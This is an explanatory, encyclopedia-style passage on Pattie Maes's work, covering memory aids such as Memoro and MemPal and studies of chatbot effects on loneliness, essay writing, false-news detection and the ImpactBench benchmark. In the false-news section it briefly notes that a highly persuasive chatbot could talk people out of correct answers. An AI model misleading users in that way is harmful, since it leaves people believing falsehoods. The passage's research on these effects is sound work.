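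Memoro, which Wazeer Zulfikar, Samantha Chan and Maes presented in 2024, speaks into the user's ear instead of using a screen. It records the user's conversations, converts them to text and stores them. When the user needs a piece of information, a large language model, the type of AI behind modern chatbots, infers what it is. The system then searches the stored text by meaning instead of by exact words, so it can connect "Genghis" with "the six-legged robot". The language model reduces the results to a very short answer, because a long one would interrupt the conversation.

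Memoro has two modes. In the first, the user asks a question aloud, such as what a colleague's daughter is called. In the second, the user only signals for help, and Memoro infers the question from the last part of the conversation. If the user has just said "and how is your daughter", they probably need her name. This mode resembles the Remembrance Agent, except that the older program made suggestions all the time, while Memoro waits for a signal.

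Zulfikar, Chan and Maes tested Memoro with 20 people who used it during a live conversation. It reduced the time they spent operating the device and made them more confident in what they recalled, without making the conversation worse. This is good evidence that a short spoken answer is less disruptive than a conventional search. But greater confidence is a benefit only if the answers are right, and a single laboratory session cannot show whether people would remember less unaided after months of use.

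A successor, MemPal, supports memory in older adults, according to the MIT Media Lab. Natasha Maniar and colleagues, including Maes, published it in 2025. An AI model uses a body-worn camera to keep a written diary of what the wearer does, and the wearer can ask aloud where their glasses or keys are. In a small test, fifteen older adults used it in their own homes and were better at finding objects with its spoken help than with no aid.

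### Why the aids did not reach the market

In 2012 Maes told Legg that so few of these inventions became products because the large companies that fund the Media Lab, which can use its inventions without paying royalties, are often slow and find it much easier to adopt a small improvement to something they already make. She also worried that companies would offer information about the objects around people mainly as advertising.

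Ten years later she mainly blamed advertising, telling Johnson that memory aids made sense but did not get built "because of this whole advertising model" and because developers did not have people's interests in mind. Johnson adds that a remembrance agent has to recognise that the Marcia who sent an email is the Marcia who edited a shared document, and that the databases that could make that connection mostly belong to companies that earn their money from advertising.

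The Remembrance Agent does not fit this explanation well. Rhodes gave the program away in the 1990s, before the large social networks existed, and still few people used it. It ran inside an editor used mainly by programmers, and the wearable version required a display over one eye.

Recent products also suggest that the technology was a larger obstacle than Maes allowed. In 2025 Microsoft released Recall, which regularly saves screenshots of a Windows computer and lets the user search them. It needs no shared database of identities because it can use whatever appears on the screen. Start-ups such as Limitless and Bee sold small devices that recorded and summarised conversations, and charged for the hardware or a subscription instead of showing advertisements. These products became practical once speech recognition and language models were good enough. Privacy was another obstacle, and Microsoft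 delayed Recall for most of a year after security researchers objected to how it stored the screenshots.

Her concern about who would control such aids has held up better. Amazon bought Bee in 2025, and in December of that year Meta, which earns nearly all its revenue from advertising, bought Limitless and stopped selling Limitless's device. Meta also sells glasses that answer spoken questions about what the wearer is looking at, which is much of what SixthSense was meant to do. Contrary to what Maes expected, companies that depend on advertising did bring these ideas to market, but users have to trust those companies with a record of their lives.

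### Teaching and running the lab

Maes taught a graduate course on ambient intelligence in 2004 and 2005. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Lecture Notes* for the 2004 course list guest speakers from across the Media Lab, including Lieberman and Hiroshi Ishii, who works on computer interfaces that people can touch and hold. In the second week of the 2005 course, students read Maes's debate with Shneiderman about agents and direct manipulation, along with Rhodes's paper on the wearable Remembrance Agent, according to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Ambient Intelligence* (2005).

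In *Introduction to Ambient Intelligence*, Maes asked students to bring half a page of questions on each week's reading, present about three papers and write a short scenario of how people might use the technology. Each student also had to design and build an original project. The course description on MIT OpenCourseWare emphasized the technology more than its social and cultural effects, whereas her later research on chatbots did the opposite.

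Several of her students continued to work on the same questions. David Merrill, whose doctoral thesis was *Interaction with embodied media* (2009), co-founded Sifteo, which sold small electronic blocks that responded when players moved them or put them side by side. Marcelo Coelho studied shape-changing surfaces in his master's thesis, *Materials of Interaction* (2008), stayed with Maes for his doctorate and now teaches design at MIT. Michael Best became a professor at Georgia Tech, where he studies computing in developing countries. Pat Pataranutaporn is now an assistant professor at the MIT Media Lab and works with Maes on how AI affects its users.

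Maes was associate head and then head of the Program in Media Arts and Sciences, the Media Lab's academic department. She was head for some period between 2011 and September 2019, by which time the composer Tod Machover held the post.

Joi Ito, the Media Lab's director, resigned on 7 September 2019 after revelations about the lab's financial dealings with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. One revelation, reported in ArtAsiaPacific's *MIT Media Lab Director Resigns Over Epstein Ties* (2019), was that Ito and other staff had concealed the full extent of those dealings. On 10 September MIT put a committee of five in charge of the lab and made Maes its chair. According to MIT News' *Leadership transition announced for MIT Media Lab*, she was responsible for the lab's future governance and the search for a new director, while Deb Roy ran operations. In a letter to the lab, *Next steps for the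 Media Lab*, Maes (2019) welcomed the independent investigation that MIT had ordered and promised reforms that would involve students and staff as well as faculty. Dava Newman, an aerospace engineer, became director in 2021.

### Honours

In 2025 Maes received the Lifetime Research Award of SIGCHI, the Association for Computing Machinery's group for human-computer interaction, as did Paul Dourish of UC Irvine. According to MIT News' *Pattie Maes receives ACM SIGCHI Lifetime Research Award* (2025), she was honoured mainly for advocating that human agency be central to research on AI and human-computer interaction. The article also cites her wearable devices and the 1995 paper on Ringo, the second-most-cited paper from SIGCHI. Of these, the Ringo paper has the clearest influence, since recommendation systems reached the mass public and her wearable devices did not.

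The 2012 Classic Paper award came from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), which gives it to papers from one of its much earlier conferences, although Maes's MIT Media Lab biography describes it as a prize for the most influential AI paper of the year. The winning paper was probably *Learning Interface Agents*, which Maes and Kozierok presented at the association's 1993 conference and which covers the mail and calendar assistants.

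Maes also holds honorary doctorates from the VUB, where she trained, and from the Open Universiteit in the Netherlands. An older MIT Media Lab biography lists only the VUB doctorate, so that one came first.

Newsweek, Time Digital, People and Fast Company have put Maes on lists of notable people. Her current biography dates the Newsweek list to 2000, but MIT News' *Here & There* reported it in April 1997, when the magazine chose her for her software agents and Firefly. The error probably comes from the older biography, which calls the list "100 Americans to watch for" in the year 2000.

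## Measuring what chatbots do to their users

Maes, who holds the Germeshausen professorship and heads Fluid Interfaces, now also leads Advancing Humans with AI (AHA) with Pat Pataranutaporn. The MIT Media Lab launched the programme on 10 April 2025 with a symposium whose line-up included Jaron Lanier, Maes's opponent in the debates of the 1990s. While companies devote enormous resources to making AI more capable, AHA aims to find out how people respond to it and how to design it so that they benefit. When the lab announced the programme, it named concerns including manipulation, unhealthy relationships with AI, and overreliance, which means leaning on an AI system so much that one's own judgement or skill suffers.

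Maes had warned in those years that a tool that extends an ability can also weaken it, but she had no measurements of how often this happens. Since 2025 she has co-authored several studies, led by students and colleagues, that look for such effects in people who use chatbots. She is the last author on two of them, one on essay writing and one on false news, a position that usually goes to the person who supervised the work.

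### Loneliness and time spent with ChatGPT

Many people turn to chatbots for company or emotional support. The Reddit community r/MyBoyfriendisAI alone draws more than 85,000 visitors a week, according to the MIT Media Lab. In March 2025 the lab and OpenAI published two studies of how people's emotional lives relate to their use of ChatGPT. One combined an analysis of real conversations with surveys of users. The other was a randomised trial by Maes, six Media Lab colleagues and four people from OpenAI. The researchers registered their plan in advance, according to the Media Lab. This leaves less room to pick out flattering results afterwards, which matters when a company helps to study its own product.

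*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week study of 981 people that collected more than 300,000 messages. The researchers randomly assigned each person a chatbot that used text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice. They also assigned each person personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Participants had to use the chatbot for at least five minutes a day and could continue for as long as they liked. The researchers measured loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, such as finding it hard to stop.

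Because participants were assigned at random, a difference between the groups at the end would probably be an effect of the voice or the topic. Fang and colleagues found no significant effect of either on any of the four outcomes, although the conversations did differ. An earlier version of the paper reported some differences between voice and text, so news stories from March 2025 may give the chatbot's design more weight than the final analysis supports. Fang and colleagues could still have missed a small effect, since each of the nine combinations of version and topic had only about 109 people.

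People who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever version they had, and this finding made headlines. Because they chose how much to use it, the finding doesn't show that heavy use caused those outcomes. Heavy use may make people lonely, lonely people may talk to a chatbot more, or something else, such as a bereavement, may cause both. The same problem affects the finding that people who trusted the chatbot and felt socially drawn to it tended to be more dependent on it. Fang herself was wary of concluding that more use necessarily does harm, as she explained in MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI Study Finds Links Between ChatGPT Use and Loneliness*.

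Every participant used a chatbot, so the trial also could not show whether people would have been better off without one. To find out, researchers would have to assign some people to use ChatGPT a lot, others a little and others not at all. Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026), based on about 2,000 Claude users, gives another reason not to focus only on hours, since people's wellbeing tended to be more closely linked to how they approached AI than to how much they used Claude.

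### Essays and brain recordings

The best-known of these studies is probably *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, which Nataliya Kosmyna of the Media Lab led and posted online in June 2025. She and her colleagues, including Maes, recruited students from five universities around Boston and gave them 20 minutes to write a short essay on a question from the SAT, the American university entrance test. One question was whether people should always think before they speak. Eighteen students could use only ChatGPT, 18 could use Google without AI answers, and 18 had no online tools. Each student wrote three essays in separate sessions under the same conditions.

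The students wore electrode caps for electroencephalography (EEG), which measures the tiny voltage changes that brain activity produces at the scalp. The researchers used these recordings to estimate connectivity, which is how strongly the signals at different electrodes were statistically related. The students without tools showed the strongest and widest connectivity, and the ChatGPT group the weakest.

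The team also asked the students to quote a sentence from the essay they had just written. According to Make Tech Easier, 83% of the ChatGPT group could not, compared with about 11% of each of the other groups. Each group had 18 students, so 15 failed in the ChatGPT group and two in each of the others.

Eighteen of the students returned for a fourth session and swapped conditions, writing on a topic they had already covered. Those who had used ChatGPT now worked without tools. Their connectivity rose, but not to the level of students who had worked without tools from the start. Kosmyna and her colleagues saw this as a hint of "cognitive debt", a harm that builds up when people repeatedly rely on a tool instead of thinking for themselves. Connectivity also rose in the students who switched from no tools to ChatGPT. Adam Green, a neuroscientist at Georgetown University, said in Scientific American's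 *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* that this is the opposite of what one might expect. Kosmyna suggested that students might gain more from a chatbot after they have thought about a subject for themselves.

Green also noted that the fourth session had very few participants, and that rewriting an old essay may use the brain differently from writing a new one. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), researchers in Vienna and Dresden, wrote a longer critique, *Comment on* *Your Brain on ChatGPT*. They praised the team for collecting a valuable dataset but calculated that a study of this type needs about 159 participants to detect a medium-sized effect reliably. Some comparisons between essay topics used only two to four essays per group.

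Stanković and colleagues had more serious objections to the EEG analysis. Kosmyna's team ran up to 1,000 statistical tests on pairs of electrodes. At the usual threshold, one test in 20 gives a positive result by chance, so 1,000 tests would produce about 50 false findings without a correction. The paper mentions a correction, but the critics could not tell how consistently the team had applied it. They also pointed out that a "significant connection" in the paper means one that was stronger in one group than in another, so a group with fewer of them does not necessarily have less active brains. In one frequency band, the ChatGPT group had more of these connections than the students working alone.

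The difference in recall is large enough to be convincing even in a small study, but it may simply reflect that people are bad at quoting text they did not write. A student using a search engine still has to write the sentences, while ChatGPT can supply them. The Google group remembered their sentences as well as the students without tools did. Stanković and colleagues argued that this counts against the idea that handing part of a task to a tool always harms people's thinking. Poor recall of the sentences does not show that students learned less about the subject, and the study team did not report how well they remembered their arguments.

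Kosmyna had already been more cautious than much of the press. She told Scientific American that the study could not show "dumbness in the brain" or the long-term effects of habitual use, and that more connectivity is not always better. In *FAQ for "Your Brain on ChatGPT"*, Kosmyna and Hauptmann (2025) asked journalists to avoid words such as "brain rot" and "damage", and pointed to the paper's list of limitations. They said they had released the paper before peer review because chatbots were spreading quickly and they wanted feedback sooner. The FAQ came before the critique from Vienna and Dresden and does not cover the statistics.

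### Learning to spot false news

Being unable to quote an essay written with ChatGPT is a problem mainly for someone who wanted to learn from writing it. A study of false news tested more directly whether people lose a skill. Other researchers had already shown that a conversation with a chatbot can weaken belief in a conspiracy theory. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), Anku Rani, Valdemar Danry and colleagues asked whether such conversations also teach people to recognise falsehoods by themselves. Rani and Danry, both doctoral students at the Media Lab, led the work and presented it in April 2026 at CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction.

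Sixty-seven people in the US and UK completed three sessions, at the start of the study and after two and four weeks. In each session, a participant judged four news items, each a headline with a picture. Two were real and two were AI-generated fakes. The participant then discussed each item with a chatbot for up to nine rounds and judged it again. Finally, the participant judged new items without help. The chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and could search the web, had instructions to persuade people who were wrong and to reinforce the view of people who were right.

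In the conversations, people who started with the wrong answer changed it in 81% of cases, and people who started with the right one nearly always kept it. The conversations raised accuracy by 22.4 percentage points in the first session, 15.3 in the second and 26.1 in the third. The average, 21.3, is the source of the "21%" in news reports. That figure probably overstates the chatbot's benefit, because before the study the researchers removed the six of 55 items that the chatbot had misclassified. Outside the laboratory a chatbot makes mistakes, and one this persuasive could also talk people out of correct answers.

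MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* describes the 15% drop as a fall in unaided performance compared with before the study started, but in the paper the drop is between the ends of two sessions. Participants judging new items straight after using the chatbot were 15.3 percentage points less accurate in week 4 than in week 0. Their accuracy at the start of a session, before that day's conversations with the chatbot, is a better test of lasting skill.

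| Measure | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Same items, before and after talking to the chatbot (average of three sessions) | +21.3 | Yes |
| New items just after using the chatbot, week 4 compared with week 0 | −15.3 | Yes |
| Items at the start of a session, week 4 compared with week 0 | −6.8 | No |

The true change in accuracy at the start of a session could plausibly be anywhere from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7. So there is no sign that a month of conversations taught people to spot fake news, and only weak evidence that the conversations made them worse at it after time away from the chatbot.

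The larger drop at the end of a session came almost entirely from fake items. This fits the explanation that people stop looking for signs of fakery when they are used to a chatbot doing it. But participants may also have been tired after a 40-minute session, or have lost interest by the third one. Rani and colleagues acknowledged that fatigue could have contributed, and that they had no group who judged the news for a month without AI. Such a group would show how much accuracy falls without AI.

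The written answers add little certainty. Rani and colleagues sorted the participants into five types and classed 21% as "Dependency Developers", who had become more passive. However, they quoted the same person's remark about having been "fairly passive" as an example of both this type and the "Growing Skeptics", who had distanced themselves from the chatbot. A more informative result is that 27% became more convinced over the month that the chatbot was teaching them something, although the group as a whole did not improve.

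### A coach instead of a crutch

As a remedy, the team proposes a chatbot that coaches the user. A chatbot that acts as a crutch tells the user that a picture is fake because the shadows fall in different directions. A coach would ask where the light seems to come from and let the user find the mistake. This takes longer, but the user practises a method that also works on other pictures.

The news study's support for this comes from its conversations. Rani and colleagues had an AI model label each one for strategies the chatbot happened to use, such as asking guiding questions or giving away the answer at the start, and then checked which strategies went with better detection of fake items. Guiding questions had a slightly negative correlation with accuracy during the conversation (−0.18), but a positive one afterwards, when people were on their own (0.29).

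That is a weak basis for a design. The second correlation is barely significant by the usual test, and the researchers examined many strategies at several stages, so chance would probably produce a few results like it. Guiding questions also correlated more strongly (0.46) with accuracy before the conversation. Rani and colleagues took this as a possible sign of learning over the four weeks, but the chatbot may simply have asked more questions of people who were already good at the task. Some other kinds of questioning went with worse results. For example, people did worse on their own if the chatbot had asked how confident they were.

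Danry and Maes had tested a similar idea in an earlier experiment, published in 2023. People were better at recognising faulty arguments when an AI system phrased its explanation as a question than when it stated the explanation. The experiment compared the two designs directly, but it measured how people did with the system's help, not what they could do later without it. A stronger test would randomly assign people to a coaching chatbot, a chatbot that gives answers, or no chatbot, and compare their skills a few weeks later.

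### Scoring models instead of people

Studies like these are slow. By the time the news study appeared in 2026, OpenAI had released several newer models than the one it tested. A faster approach is to test the chatbots themselves for behaviour that researchers already believe is good or bad for people. ImpactBench, which Maes co-authored and AHA launched on 7 October 2026, takes this approach. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues describe 809 metrics drawn from 26 benchmarks, or standard tests. Each metric defines an observable behaviour in a conversation and classifies it as desirable or undesirable. For example, when a student needs help with a problem, the chatbot should guide the student towards a solution rather than simply do the work.

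The system simulates all the users, who vary in age and background. Each brings a problem to the chatbot and talks about it over several turns. Another AI model then judges whether the behaviour occurred in the conversation. The team ran 48,540 conversations with ten models, six for each combination of metric and model.

The models showed the desirable behaviours in 68.7% of evaluations and avoided the undesirable ones in 53.1%. They did well on privacy, creativity and emotional support. They did worst on learning and skill development, where they showed desirable behaviour 45.9% of the time and avoided undesirable behaviour 16.3% of the time. The gap between the best and worst models was 38.6 points for avoiding undesirable behaviour and 15.9 points for showing desirable behaviour. Rankings also changed with the age of the simulated user and the weight given to each area, so ImpactBench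 does not identify one model as the best for everyone.

To check the AI judge, the researchers asked human experts to review some of the conversations. The majority of experts agreed with the judge in 83.3% of cases. Two judges who gave verdicts at random would also agree fairly often, so researchers use a statistic called Cohen's kappa, which counts only agreement beyond chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

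Archiwaranguprok and colleagues report that the experts and the judge agreed in 83.3% of cases, with a kappa of 0.667. These figures imply a chance agreement of 50%, since (0.833 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) ≈ 0.667. That is reasonable agreement for judgements of this sort, but the experts would still overrule the judge in one case out of six.

ImpactBench measures how models behave towards simulated users. Despite its full name, it does not measure AI's effects on real people, such as loneliness or a loss of writing skill. A high score predicts a benefit only if the behaviour helps people, and the evidence for that comes from earlier research. Some of that research is strong, but the news study's evidence for guiding questions is not. If coaching makes no lasting difference, a model could score well on the coaching metrics without teaching anyone anything. ImpactBench is more useful for comparing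 models, and for showing developers which behaviours to examine first, than as evidence of harm.

### What Maes wants from designers

According to the MIT Media Lab, Maes discussed her research on AI and human cognition with The Washington Post and argued in a Bloomberg Businessweek interview that AI should augment cognition rather than replace it. At the launch of AHA, she called AI "a human design problem" as well as an engineering one. She wanted systems to support people without diminishing their dignity, and people to keep their sense of agency and purpose as AI spreads.

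Her main worry in the news study was the effect on people's thinking. She told MIT News that people who "delegate" their thinking will not get better at that kind of problem-solving, and that schools and universities especially need to know this. Her software agents of the 1990s also offered delegation, but even then she thought some abilities were worth keeping. She counts the ability to question and analyse information among them, because people need it to solve problems and form their own opinions.

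ImpactBench partly addresses the question of who should decide what counts as good behaviour in a chatbot. Any researcher or specialist can propose a metric if they justify it with published or other empirical research. The results are public. An "AI Nutrition Label" summarises them for each model and links to the conversations behind the scores, so users can compare chatbots on more than price and ability.

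A label helps only people who want what it recommends. Danry described choosing between a chatbot that gives answers and one that asks questions as a trade-off between speed and effort, and many people use chatbots to save effort. A company whose chatbot answered every question with another question could lose those users to a competitor. The designers Maes hopes to persuade would have to work out when a user wants to learn rather than just get the answer.
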